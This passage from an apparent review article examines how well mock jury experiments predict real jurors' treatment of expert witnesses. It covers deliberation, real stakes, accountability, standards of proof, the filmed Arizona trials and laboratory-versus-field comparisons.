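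The pattern may not hold for every expert, either. The Jury Expert also describes a civil case in which a female automotive engineer won higher damages than a male one, although automotive engineering is not a stereotypically feminine field. McKimmie, Schuller and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Impact of Gender-Role Congruence on the Persuasiveness of Expert Testimony* that the earlier experiments varied the subject of the case, not what the expert knew. So it is unclear whether jurors were responding to a belief about the expert's competence or to something else about the case.

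### When individual answers are enough

Nuñez, McCrea and Culhane are right that leaving out deliberation can mislead researchers more than recruiting students does, at least about the size of an effect on verdicts. Students and other adults reach similar verdicts on average, but a 10-point effect on individual jurors' verdicts can become a 25-point or a 1-point effect on jury verdicts. Researchers can correct for part of this difference without assembling juries.

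Individual answers are enough to test whether a cue changes private opinion, and they are more efficient than jury verdicts. Suppose a researcher has 192 participants and a cue that raises each person's chance of favouring the expert's side from 50 to 60 per cent. Comparing 96 private votes with another 96 gives about a 29 per cent chance of a significant result. If the same people form 32 juries that follow majority rule, the effect on verdicts grows to 18 points, but there are only 16 verdicts in each condition, and the chance falls to about 19 per cent. Both studies are too small, and the one with juries also costs more to run. Devine and colleagues found that many experiments with deliberating groups did not analyse jury verdicts, typically because they had too few juries or the verdicts varied too little.

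To predict jury verdicts from jurors' individual answers, researchers need actual votes and a realistic baseline. They can then apply majority rule, or a version that favours acquittal, and report how much the prediction depends on that choice. Ratings of the expert's credibility cannot be used this way. Votes from a case much more evenly balanced than the trials of interest are also unsuitable, because the baseline largely determines whether deliberation enlarges or removes the expert's effect.

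This approach fails when discussion changes what jurors know or which arguments they hear. The credibility ratings in the experiment by Salerno and colleagues suggest that cross-examination is one example. The influence of credentials when testimony is complex is probably another. Cooper and colleagues found that impressive credentials helped a biochemist who spoke in jargon, but each of their participants had to make sense of the jargon alone. In the Delaware sample, about one person in six had moderate or substantial work experience involving science or mathematics. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from a population like this, nearly nine in ten would include at least one person with that experience. Such a juror might explain the chemistry and make the biochemist's credentials less important, or might be impressed by the credentials and persuade the other jurors.

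To test how deliberation changes an expert's influence, researchers could have all participants vote after the trial, then randomly assign some to deliberate and others to spend the same time reviewing the evidence alone before everyone votes again. Neither Salerno and colleagues nor the Delaware researchers included a group that reviewed the evidence alone, so they could not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having longer to think.

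## Do real consequences change how jurors weigh an expert?

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. The US Supreme Court, in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), treated this as a reason to distrust jury experiments. An Arkansas jury had convicted Ardia McCree of murdering a shop owner during a robbery, after the judge removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty. McCree argued that removing such people makes a jury more likely to convict. He submitted 15 studies, but the Court thought only six tried to measure this effect. It had found three of those six too tentative in 1968. The other three included a poll of 2,068 adults and an experiment with 288 Californians eligible for jury service. The Court had "serious doubts" about their value because the participants were not sworn jurors deciding "the fate of an actual capital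 defendant".

This objection did not decide the case, because the Court assumed that the studies were sound and ruled against McCree anyway. The Court put more weight on another flaw, that only one of the six studies had tried to account for people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them judging guilt fairly. It also gave no evidence that an oath or a real defendant changes how people respond. McCree's claim was about a difference between two groups, and if real stakes made both groups equally cautious, each would convict less often but the difference would remain. Similarly, the question for research on experts is whether consequentiality (participants' belief that their decision will really affect someone) changes how much an expert sways them.

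### Six attempts to make the stakes real

Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, consider three ways to test the effect of real consequences. Researchers could tell mock jurors that their decision is real, but psychology students who have signed up for a study are hard to fool. They could tell real jurors that their decision is hypothetical and then carry out the verdict, which no judge would allow. Or they could seat a second jury at a real trial, which is slow and expensive. Bornstein and McCabe found only five direct tests, the latest from 1986.

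Diamond and Zeisel (1974) added a second and a third jury to ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. The extra juries sat in the courtroom throughout, received the usual juror's fee and deliberated in their own rooms, but knew their verdicts would not count.

The other four tests used campus discipline cases, where students might believe that a university wanted their judgment. Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, used a student accused of stealing an exam and sharing the questions. Suggs and Berman (1979) told some participants that a department chair wanted students' views on a plagiarism case. In Kaplan and Krupa (1986), *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, 215 students judged someone accused of cheating on an exam they had all taken.

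Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick (1979), in *Role Playing and the Study of Jury Behavior*, used the most elaborate deception. The accused student had supposedly vandalised a nearby campus and won a change of venue because of the publicity. An assistant in a jacket and tie played the cochairman of the disciplinary committee. Another posed as a participant and was excused after saying she had read about the case in the student newspaper.

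| Test | Average decisions when the stakes seemed real | Did participants believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Zeisel | Fewer convictions | The stakes were real |
| Wilson and Donnerstein | More convictions | Not reported |
| Kerr and colleagues | No significant difference | 7 of 108 showed suspicion or confusion |
| Suggs and Berman | No difference in penalties | 69% had at least some doubt that the case was real |
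| Kaplan and Krupa | More convictions, at least in some conditions | Three saw through it and were dropped |

The courtroom test is the most realistic, but its result is hard to interpret. One extra jury was drawn at random from people left over in the jury pool, and the other was made up of people the lawyers had rejected. The real jury had survived challenges from both sides, so it may have been more lenient because of who was on it. The test also covered only ten trials. Even if an extra jury had convicted in five trials where the real jury acquitted, and agreed with it in the other five, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 6 per cent of the time.

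Kerr and colleagues provide the best evidence that stakes make little difference to average verdicts. Their mock and "actual" jurors also deliberated for about the same time and turned individual opinions into group verdicts in much the same way. However, if the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on individual votes would be about 13 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

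Kaplan and Krupa report in their abstract that student participants who thought the case was real convicted more often. According to Bornstein and McCabe, this happened only when the evidence was weak and the students would choose the punishment. The defendant might have gained an unfair advantage in the students' own exam, and Kaplan and Krupa suggest that this may have made them quick to convict. Courts try to keep people with such a personal interest in a case off juries, so this result is a poor guide to real jurors.

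In a later experiment by Breau and Brook (2007), participants who believed a hearing was real deliberated longer and were more lenient. The finding on leniency matches the courtroom test, but the finding on length of deliberation conflicts with that of Kerr and colleagues. Together, the six tests give no reliable way to correct mock jurors' average verdicts for the lack of real consequences. The five earlier tests also all concerned crimes or student misconduct, whereas many experiments on experts, including the PCB trial, use civil claims for money.

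### When stakes change what sways people

Wilson and Donnerstein's first experiment is more worrying for research on experts than any of these differences in average verdicts. They varied how attractive the accused student's character was, which influenced judgments of guilt when participants thought the case was hypothetical but not when they thought it was real. If an expert's credentials worked the same way, they would sway mock jurors but not real ones. Bornstein and McCabe's summary table does not list this interaction.

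This evidence is limited in several ways. An effect in one group and none in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the interaction, as with the clinical and statistical experts discussed earlier. The participants who thought the case was real also convicted more often, which may have left less room for character to affect their verdicts. In the second experiment, the student's physical attractiveness had no effect on either group, so that experiment could not show whether real stakes weaken such a cue.

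The accused's character did influence recommended punishments in both groups, perhaps because character seems more relevant to what someone deserves than to what they did. If so, participants with real stakes used character where they thought it was relevant rather than simply ignoring it. An expert's doctorate is somewhat relevant to whether the expert is right, so jurors with real stakes might not ignore it either.

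In Suggs and Berman's study, participants who believed their opinions might have some effect gave lighter penalties when they heard mitigating testimony, whether from the defendant or from someone else. Among those who knew the case was hypothetical, nothing the researchers varied, including the testimony, made a reliable difference. The hypothetical setting seems to have hidden an effect of testimony in this study, whereas in Wilson and Donnerstein it seems to have produced an effect of character.

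Both results loosely fit the two-route models if the accused's character counts as a peripheral cue and mitigating testimony as substance. In Suggs and Berman's experiment, some participants were told that their opinions might count, but 64 per cent of them doubted that their opinions would affect the outcome. Real stakes may therefore have a larger effect than the experiment shows, or the result may be due more to chance than to stakes.

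None of the five tests varied an expert's testimony or credentials. Bornstein and McCabe mention that expert testimony about eyewitness memory might have a larger or smaller effect in simulations than in real trials, but only as an illustration. The case for expecting a difference therefore depends on how stakes affect judgment in general. Stakes could make jurors try harder, make them feel answerable to other people, or change how sure they need to be before convicting. MacCoun argues that none of these three possibilities gives a compelling reason to expect real and mock jurors to reason differently in kind, though he accepts that effects may differ in size.

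### Trying harder

In Wilson and Donnerstein's third experiment, participants who thought the case was real remembered more of the evidence. This suggests they paid more attention, and people who pay more attention should rely less on an expert's manner or CV if they can follow the testimony.

MacCoun replies that researchers have mostly tested the two-route models on consumer advertising, which people have little reason to think about, whereas judging even an imaginary trial is absorbing. He cites a 2004 experiment by Shestowsky and Horowitz in which even mock jurors with relatively little motivation to scrutinise the evidence responded to the quality of the arguments. Bornstein and McCabe have also seen mock juries argue heatedly about fictional people.

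The argument that mock jurors find the task absorbing is convincing for people who deliberate in a room, but less so for someone reading alone at a screen. In the online study of emotion in civil trials described earlier, a fifth of the Mechanical Turk workers failed attention checks, which suggests that the task doesn't absorb everyone.

Researchers cannot give mock jurors a real defendant, but they can pay people for accurate answers and see whether their judgments improve. According to MacCoun, even very large payments have had no consistent effect on the quality of decisions in engaging tasks. He cites a review by Camerer and Hogarth (1999) and a passage in Bornstein and McCabe. But that passage cites the same review for the claim that incentives have "robust effects on behavior". Both claims can be true, because payment may make people work harder without improving their decisions. Bornstein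 and McCabe also describe a more extensive review by Hertwig and Ortmann, which found that payment often brings decisions closer to the standards of rational choice theory, though the effects varied a great deal.

Hertwig and Ortmann left out tasks with no clear standard of good performance. Most trials lack such a standard because nobody knows the right verdict, so we can learn only a little about jurors from evidence about payment. That evidence is more relevant to whether effort improves people's judgment at all, which seems to depend on whether they have the knowledge to benefit from it.

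A gambling experiment by Kühberger and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that higher stakes protect people from superficial influences. People tend to choose a sure thing when the options are described as gains and to gamble when the same options are described as losses. Kühberger and colleagues found this framing effect when the payoffs were large but not when they were small, so raising the stakes made the wording matter more. It made no difference whether the payoffs were real or imaginary. Participants seem to have imagined large stakes well enough to act as if they were real, which is encouraging for simulations. The comparison with juries is imperfect because a juror's decision, unlike a gambler's, mainly affects someone else.

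How much extra effort helps jurors weigh an expert should depend on the testimony. A juror who tries harder can spot the flaw in a plainly described study, but in the persuasion experiment described earlier, readers who took the task seriously still relied on the source when the message was ambiguous. An experiment without stakes may therefore exaggerate the influence of credentials more when testimony is simple than when it is complex.

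### Answering to other people

Real jurors face the litigants in open court, and the lawyers can have each juror asked to confirm the verdict. Bornstein and McCabe overstate the evidence when they say an abundance of research shows that people who must justify their decisions reason in a more rational and complex way. In the review they cite, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) ask when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

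As MacCoun explains the theory, people who do not know their audience's views look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before others can find them. If they know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own towards them. If they learn only after deciding that they are accountable, they may just defend the decision.

MacCoun thinks accountability gives no clear reason to reject mock jury data. He argues that cases that reach trial are usually contested, so the people watching are unlikely to share a single view, and that jurors are partly anonymous and do not have to explain their verdict publicly. But if the people watching disagree, jurors have an audience whose views they don't know, which is the condition under which accountability encourages self-criticism. Jurors also know from the start that they will have to discuss the case with strangers. Someone who fills in a questionnaire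 alone has no such audience, so on this point the theory does predict a difference between real jurors and those mock jurors.

Chaiken's 1980 experiment provides some direct evidence about persuasion. The participants who were unmoved by an author's likability expected only a later discussion, with no real consequences for anyone. Expecting a discussion may therefore be enough to weaken a peripheral cue such as likability. If so, researchers could recreate part of what real jurors experience, without deceiving anyone, by telling participants beforehand that they will have to explain their verdict to people they have not met.

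Accountability might weaken some cues but strengthen others. Jurors who expect to justify their verdict might give more weight to an expert's credentials, such as a doctorate and twenty years' experience, because these are easy to defend, while likability is an embarrassing reason to give. General research on accountability isn't enough to tell whether this happens, because it depends on which reasons other jurors will accept.

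### The standard of proof

Stakes could also affect verdicts without changing what jurors think of the expert. Suppose that a juror wants to minimise the expected cost of a mistake, and let *C* be the cost of convicting an innocent person and *A* the cost of acquitting a guilty one. The juror should convict if the probability of guilt is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *A*)

If convicting an innocent person (*C*) is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one (*A*), the threshold for conviction is 80 per cent. A real defendant makes a wrongful conviction much worse than it is on paper, but MacCoun points out that a wrongful acquittal is also worse in a real trial. If both mistakes become ten times as bad, the threshold stays at 80 per cent. It rises only if *C* grows by a larger factor than *A*. For example, if *C* grows tenfold and *A* fivefold, the threshold becomes 89 per cent. MacCoun sees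 no particular reason to expect such an imbalance.

Real trials provide some evidence that consequences affect verdicts. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871, when England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. They compared changes across offences to estimate how abolition affected verdicts. The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) reports that abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points. The chance of conviction also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic. Neither change should have affected convictions if jurors had cared only about avoiding mistakes and harsher punishments had made wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals proportionally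 worse.

Some of these juries may have spared defendants they were sure were guilty because they thought hanging too harsh for the crime, not because they required stronger proof. The comparison is also between severe and milder punishments in real cases, and Bornstein and McCabe warn that going from no consequences to some may be different from going from small consequences to large ones.

Mock jurors respond less consistently to the severity of the penalty. Vidmar found in 1972 that they acquitted most often when the only alternative was a conviction for first-degree murder. Freedman and colleagues (1994) argued that in such experiments, the amount of evidence the charge required had varied along with the severity of the penalty. When they held the required evidence constant, severe penalties did not reduce convictions. Kaplan objected that the effect depends on whether jurors believe the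 penalty will be carried out. His experiment with Krupa offers some support, since convictions were lowest when participants thought the case was real and an authority would impose a severe punishment. But if the groups were equal in size, only about 27 people were in that group, so their conviction rate has a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points.

A higher threshold for conviction would change an expert's effect on verdicts even if jurors weighed the testimony as before. The table uses the invented short trial from the earlier dilution example, in which an expert's doctorate adds half a point to every juror's total. The strict standard requires one more point to convict than the lenient one.

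| Invented case | Standard of proof | Convict without the doctorate | Convict with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Lenient | 50% | 69% | +19 points |
| Balanced | Strict | 16% | 31% | +15 points |
| Strong for the prosecution | Lenient | 84% | 93% | +9 points |
| Strong for the prosecution | Strict | 50% | 69% | +19 points |

In the strong case, the stricter standard doubles the effect of the doctorate because it puts more jurors close to changing their vote. In the balanced case, it makes the effect slightly smaller. A difference in votes between real and hypothetical conditions would therefore not prove that stakes change how people weigh an expert. Researchers should also ask jurors to estimate the probability of guilt, which should stay the same if only the standard has changed.

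### An experiment on stakes and experts

MacCoun is right that no theory predicts that real jurors reason in a fundamentally different way from mock jurors. His argument supports using mock jury experiments to test whether a cue can influence people at all, but not to estimate how much an expert's credentials matter in court. Effort, accountability and the standard of proof could each change the size of that effect, and not always in the same direction.

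A campus hearing could test this directly. An expert in detecting plagiarism, with either strong or modest credentials, would testify against a student, and half of the participants would be told that their decision was binding. The researchers would need nearly 800 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point interaction between stakes and credentials. If only 70 per cent of those told that their decision was binding believed it, the interaction would shrink to 14 points and the study would need about 1,600 people. Kerr and colleagues showed that careful staging can convince most participants, but doing this for so many people would be a large undertaking.

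Ross proposes seating mock juries at real trials, as researchers have done in Illinois, Oxford and, more recently, Korea. These "shadow" juries see a real defendant and real witnesses but know that their verdict will not count, so they are useful for isolating the effect of consequences if the court avoids the weakness of the 1974 test. To do that, the court could let the lawyers make their challenges first and then draw lots to decide which of the remaining people serve on the real jury.

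Shadow juries could also show whether an expert's credentials matter to people watching a real trial. Ross suggests sending some shadow jurors out of the room during parts of the proceedings, and the expert's account of her qualifications could be one of those parts. But the real jury would have to hear everything, so this would not show whether qualifications matter more or less when the verdict has real consequences. Researchers would still need something like the campus hearing to test that. They could start more cheaply by giving participants the same expert and varying only whether they expect to defend their verdict to strangers.

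## How do jurors in real trials treat experts?

Researchers can almost never watch real jurors deliberate. Kalven and Zeisel once audiotaped several juries, but a tape played at a judicial conference caused an uproar, and legislators then banned such recordings in federal courts and most state courts. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, describe a single exception apart from a few deliberations filmed for television. A research team in Tucson, Arizona, filmed 50 civil trials and the deliberations that followed.

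The rest of the field data on experts comes from interviews, surveys, case studies and verdict statistics. All of it concerns real jurors whose decisions had consequences, but no researcher chose which expert they heard.

### Fifty trials in Tucson

The Arizona Supreme Court approved the filming in 1998, to help evaluate a new rule that let jurors discuss the evidence before the trial ended. Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses. The judge discusses each question with the lawyers and puts it to the witness if it is proper. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) analysed all 829 questions that jurors submitted in the 50 trials, including 197 that received no answer.

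Just over half of the trials concerned motor accidents, and most of the others concerned medical malpractice or other injuries. In 43 of the trials, a total of 122 experts testified in person, including physicians, engineers, financial analysts and academic scientists.

The researchers coded each question in two ways. They recorded whether it touched on a legal issue, such as whether the defendant had been careless, whether this had caused the injury, or how large the damages should be. They also recorded what kind of information the juror wanted. The main kinds were background facts, a witness's motives or character, a witness's credentials or experience, and "cross-checking", which meant comparing a claim with something else, such as a test result or a professional rule. When two people coded the same questions, their agreement on the kind of question was a little over 0.7, where 0 is chance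 and 1 is perfect.

Jurors submitted 257 questions for experts, and only 15 (5.8 per cent) were about credentials or experience. According to Hans, a third of the questions were about causation. Jurors asked about experts' methods and measurements more than twice as often as about their credentials. One engineer did not know the plaintiff's weight or how he had been sitting, and a juror asked, "how can you be sure he hit his shoulder?"

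Diamond and colleagues interpret these figures using the two-route models. They argue that jurors who relied on peripheral cues would have asked experts nothing or asked only about their credentials. Because most questions were about the content of the testimony, they conclude that jurors were mainly thinking through its substance.

### How much the questions prove

The low number of questions about credentials is weak evidence that credentials had little influence. Experts usually begin by describing their training and experience, as Diamond and colleagues acknowledge, so jurors have little left to ask about either. If the mock jurors in the PCB trial had been able to submit questions, even those impressed by the biochemist's credentials would probably have asked about PCBs.

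The 5.8 per cent also leaves out some peripheral matters, because questions about motives had their own code. A few of these asked whether a witness was being paid. Jurors asked 137 questions about motives or character, nearly two-thirds of them to the plaintiffs and defendants. Even if all the rest had gone to experts, only about a quarter of the questions to experts would have concerned credentials, motives or character, so the finding that jurors asked mostly about substance still holds.

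Jurors asked no questions of just over half of the experts. By Diamond and colleagues' own reasoning, this could be a sign of peripheral processing, but it could also mean that the testimony was clear or mattered little to the case. Experts made up 31 per cent of the live witnesses and received 31 per cent of the questions, although Diamond and Salerno say that they received a disproportionate number. Experts received more questions than bystanders and other fact witnesses, but fewer than the parties.

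A more basic problem is that jurors' questions show what they wanted to know, but not what decided their votes. A juror might ask a sensible question about causation, fail to follow the answer, and side with the expert who had the better CV. Diamond and colleagues accept that jurors did not necessarily base their decisions on the answers. During deliberations, jurors explicitly mentioned only 11 per cent of the questions they had submitted, although they often discussed the same topics.

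Being allowed to ask questions may make jurors think harder about the substance. In a national experiment that randomly assigned 160 trials to allow or forbid questions, jurors who could ask them felt better informed. However, in a survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, judges and lawyers reported that jurors could submit questions in only 15 per cent of state trials and 11 per cent of federal trials.

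The Tucson trials were also simpler than the trials that cause most of the concern about experts. The project excluded trials likely to last more than 12 days, and when plaintiffs won, the median award was $25,500. Most jurors can follow a physician describing a neck injury more easily than a biochemist describing "hepatomegalocytosis", so these trials are a poor test of whether credentials matter more when testimony is complex.

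Almost all jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and litigants were less willing, and the researchers could film only 22 per cent of eligible trials. ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room* reports that the team had to promise that nobody else would ever see the recordings, so other researchers cannot check the coding against them.

### In the jury room

The recordings show more clearly than the questions how jurors used expert testimony. Diamond and Salerno write that jurors know the parties pay experts to testify, and that jurors consider both an expert's credentials and the content of the testimony when deciding how much to rely on it. In a passage that Hans quotes, Diamond says the jurors who understand the evidence best tend to be the most influential.

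In one malpractice trial, the plaintiff said that a medical procedure had damaged a nerve and partly paralysed him. His expert blamed the treatment, while the defence expert blamed an infection or other ailments. A juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after nerve damage, and the defence expert said immediately. The jurors discussed this answer three times, compared it with when the symptoms had begun, and found for the defendant.

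The jurors were clearly reasoning about substance, but they relied on a medical fact that they could not check and that came from an expert working for one side. They had to trust him on that point, and his credentials may have helped to earn that trust even if nobody mentioned them. Jurors who engage with an expert's argument may therefore still be influenced by who the expert is, which fits Kruglanski and Thompson's view that credentials are one more kind of evidence.

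Jurors were less willing to take a physician's word when they thought the finding was subjective. Diamond and colleagues report that jurors preferred X-rays and MRI scans to tests of how far a patient could move, which are easier to manipulate. One juror asked what test, other than the patient's "say so", had established that he had migraine.

### What jurors say about experts

In *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials about what made an expert credible. Jurors considered both the expert and the content of the testimony, contrary to the common criticism that they judge experts mainly on subjective characteristics. Interviews like these can show what jurors notice, but not how much each consideration mattered. With only seven trials, the findings could also depend heavily on the particular experts.

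Surveys suggest that jurors are often wary of experts. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (2006), a review by Diamond, cites a three-city study by Shuman, Whitaker and Champagne in which 30 per cent of jurors said experts gave biased testimony. It also cites research by Diamond and Casper in which jurors considered experts competent and knowledgeable but expected the side that called them to influence what they said. Neither finding shows how much this suspicion affected verdicts.

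Jurors also cannot easily tell what persuaded them. To know whether an expert's doctorate changed her vote, a juror would have to know how she would have voted if he had not had one. If she favoured the distinguished expert from the start, she may have found his arguments better for that reason, and would sincerely say that the arguments convinced her.

Jurors may also prefer answers that reflect well on them. In one set of interviews by Devine and colleagues, a large majority said their jury had reviewed the evidence thoroughly. Diamond warns that jurors may not admit to considering something the judge told them to ignore, such as whether the defendant was insured. In the Arizona recordings, jurors discussed insurance in 85 per cent of cases, although the rules of evidence usually exclude it.

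Memory is another problem. Diamond notes that jurors who served together often disagree about what happened in the jury room, and that knowing the verdict can make it seem to have been inevitable. Jurors may also misjudge how open their minds were. In an interview study by Hans and Sweigart, 63 per cent of civil jurors said they had remained neutral after the opening statements. But when Diamond and colleagues asked mock jurors for their verdicts at several points in a death penalty hearing, about two-thirds chose a verdict after the prosecutor's opening statement and never changed it. This suggests that someone can feel neutral and still lean one way, though it doesn't prove that the civil jurors were wrong, because the cases were very different and the mock jurors had to pick a side when asked.

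### Verdicts in complex trials

Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, judged juries by their verdicts instead of by what jurors said. He examined 13 trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had already studied closely. They included cases on asbestos, polluted groundwater, antitrust law and trade secrets. Hans reports that Lempert considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two much less so.

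In the asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The jury assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected and awarded damages on that basis. The defence had called nobody to explain that the disease varies from person to person. Lempert blamed the trial strategy more than the jurors, which seems fair, but the case also shows how much one expert can mislead a jury when nobody contradicts him. In the groundwater trial, the problem was a confusing verdict form, and the judge's explanation added to the confusion.

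Lempert's ratings offer some reassurance about juries, but little evidence of how experts persuade them. A verdict can be defensible even if the jury reached it by trusting the more distinguished expert, because that expert may well be right. In the trade secrets trial, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet Lempert thought all but one of them favoured a sensible verdict. He explained that they could decide the case fairly without understanding the evidence as a scientist would.

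The sample is also small, and Lempert could include only trials that someone had found interesting enough to study. Even if these 13 trials had been a random sample of complex trials, two poor verdicts would be compatible with a true rate of poor verdicts anywhere from about 2 to 45 per cent.

### Strength of evidence

Larger studies have looked for the features of a trial that best predict the verdict. Hans writes that they routinely find strength of evidence to be the most important, whether judges or jurors rate the evidence. Garvey and colleagues found the same for jurors' first votes in criminal trials. In a later study, Devine and colleagues found that the strength of the prosecution's evidence strongly predicted criminal verdicts.

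This is good evidence against the view that juries ignore the case and vote on impressions, but it does not show that an expert's credentials or manner are unimportant. If a doctorate makes testimony more convincing, jurors will rate the evidence as stronger. In a statistical model that includes this rating, some of the doctorate's effect will then appear as an effect of the strength of the evidence. Using judges' ratings does not fully solve the problem, because the doctorate may have impressed the judge too. Jurors who rate the evidence after the trial may also call it strong because they voted to convict.

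Even if the strength of the evidence, perfectly measured, were the best predictor of verdicts across trials, an expert could still matter in a close one. In the invented short trial described earlier, an expert's doctorate added half a point to every juror's total and raised the conviction rate from 50 to 69 per cent. Suppose the strength of the evidence varies between trials with a standard deviation of two points, and half of the trials, chosen at random, have an expert with a doctorate. The evidence would account for 64 times as much of the variation between trials as the doctorate, but the doctorate would still change the votes of nearly one juror in five when the evidence was evenly balanced.

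### Why trial records cannot isolate an expert's style

Verdicts in trials with more and less impressive experts are hard to compare because the parties choose their experts, and may do so for reasons related to their chances of winning. A side with a distinguished expert may also have better lawyers, which would make the expert look more effective than he was. A plaintiff with a weak case might hire an unusually impressive expert to compensate, which would make the expert look less effective. Court records contain few details about each case, so a researcher cannot adjust for most of these differences.

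Settlement makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a distinguished expert raises a plaintiff's chance of winning any case by 15 percentage points, and the two sides settle unless that chance is close to 50 per cent. The plaintiffs who reach trial with a distinguished expert will then be those who would have had about a 35 per cent chance without one. Plaintiffs will win about half of their trials with or without such an expert, so the 15-point effect will not appear in trial records.

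Real litigants do not predict juries this well. Diamond and Salerno report that plaintiffs won 51 per cent of tort trials before state juries in 2005, but the rate ranged from 23 per cent in malpractice cases to 78 per cent in animal attack cases. Settlement therefore probably hides only part of an expert's effect, and nobody knows how much.

Judges usually agree with the jury's verdict, but this agreement does not show how much an expert influenced the jury, because the judge heard the same expert. Courts have let researchers randomly assign procedures, such as whether jurors may ask questions, but few litigants would let a researcher randomly choose their expert.

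### Field results and laboratory claims

The field data bear on several of the laboratory findings, though none of them tests a finding directly.

| Laboratory claim | Evidence from real jurors | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive credentials win votes when testimony is complex (Cooper and colleagues) | Arizona jurors considered credentials but asked mostly about substance | Makes reliance on credentials alone unlikely, at least in simple cases; leaves open whether they tip close votes |
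| Mock jurors distrust highly paid experts who testify often (Cooper and Neuhaus) | Arizona jurors knew that experts were paid; 30% of surveyed jurors said experts gave biased testimony | Supports the suspicion, but not an effect on verdicts |
| Clinical testimony persuades representative mock jurors more than it persuades students (McCabe and colleagues) | Arizona jurors were sceptical of physicians' subjective findings | Suggests that deference to clinicians has limits; there was no comparison with students |
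| Mock juries mostly discuss the substance of expert testimony (Salerno and colleagues) | Arizona juries engaged actively with the content | Supports it |
| A nervous expert is much less credible (Cramer and colleagues) | Interviewed jurors said they considered the messenger, but nobody varied the delivery | Neither supports nor weakens it |

The closest match is between Salerno and colleagues' mock juries and the real juries in Arizona. Credentials were the subject of about 4 per cent of the mock juries' comments on the experts and 5.8 per cent of the Arizona jurors' questions. However, the first figure covers remarks made during deliberation and the second covers questions asked during the trial. Both groups also had little reason to bring up credentials, as explained earlier.

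Diamond interprets the PCB experiment differently from Cooper and colleagues, who thought jurors relied on the biochemist's credentials because they could not follow his jargon. In *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, she argues that credentials and technical language help experts whom jurors can understand, and that jurors are more likely to reject testimony they find unintelligible. The comprehension scores described earlier are consistent with her interpretation, though the test may have been too easy to reveal confusion.

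The two accounts imply opposite advice for a lawyer whose distinguished expert cannot explain himself clearly. The Arizona trials cannot show which is right, because too little of their testimony was that hard to understand. The chemistry in Lempert's trade secrets trial did seem to baffle the jurors. Their preferences were sensible, but they could have reached them either by trusting an expert's credentials or by setting the chemistry aside and deciding on the rest of the evidence.

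## How often do laboratory effects hold outside the laboratory?

Evidence from real trials cannot isolate how much an expert's credentials or manner changed a verdict. In other areas of psychology, researchers have measured the same effects in the laboratory and in the field, so they can check how often the results agree. These comparisons give a rough idea of how far to trust a laboratory finding that nobody has tested in the field.

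### Pairs of laboratory and field estimates

In 1999, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman collected meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of one effect, and kept those that gave separate averages for laboratory and field studies. This gave them 38 pairs of effects, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and they concluded that psychologists had been discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

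Other psychologists often cited this result as a reason to expect their own new laboratory findings to generalise. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. Without one extreme pair, the overall correlation was almost the same as before (0.71, or 0.64 with the pair included), but it varied widely between branches of psychology.

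| Branch of psychology | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field effects | Effects that reversed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial and organisational | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation between laboratory and field results falls to 0.55. Research on persuasion belongs to social psychology, where about a quarter of the effects reversed direction outside the laboratory.

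In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests a reason for the gap. Workplace researchers try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often invent a situation that they hope will produce the same thoughts and feelings. Mock jury experiments are hard to classify this way because they copy the real task, a verdict on a case, but usually leave out most of the courtroom.

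Mitchell found that 23 per cent of small laboratory effects reversed in the field, compared with 6 per cent of medium effects and 3 per cent of large ones. He expressed every effect as a correlation, *r*, and counted those up to 0.20 as small. If half of mock jurors convict and equal numbers get each version of the expert, an *r* of 0.10 is a difference of 10 percentage points in the conviction rate. Most of the effects of experts on verdicts described so far are therefore small by his standard, including the effect of about 17 points for the blind expert in the malpractice trial.

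Small effects reverse more often mainly because they start closer to zero. The differences between Mitchell's paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. If field effects differed from laboratory effects by random amounts of that size, an effect of 0.10 would reverse about 29 per cent of the time, one of 0.30 about 5 per cent, and one of 0.50 less than 1 per cent, which is close to what he found. The higher reversal rate therefore does not mean that researchers study small effects less carefully.

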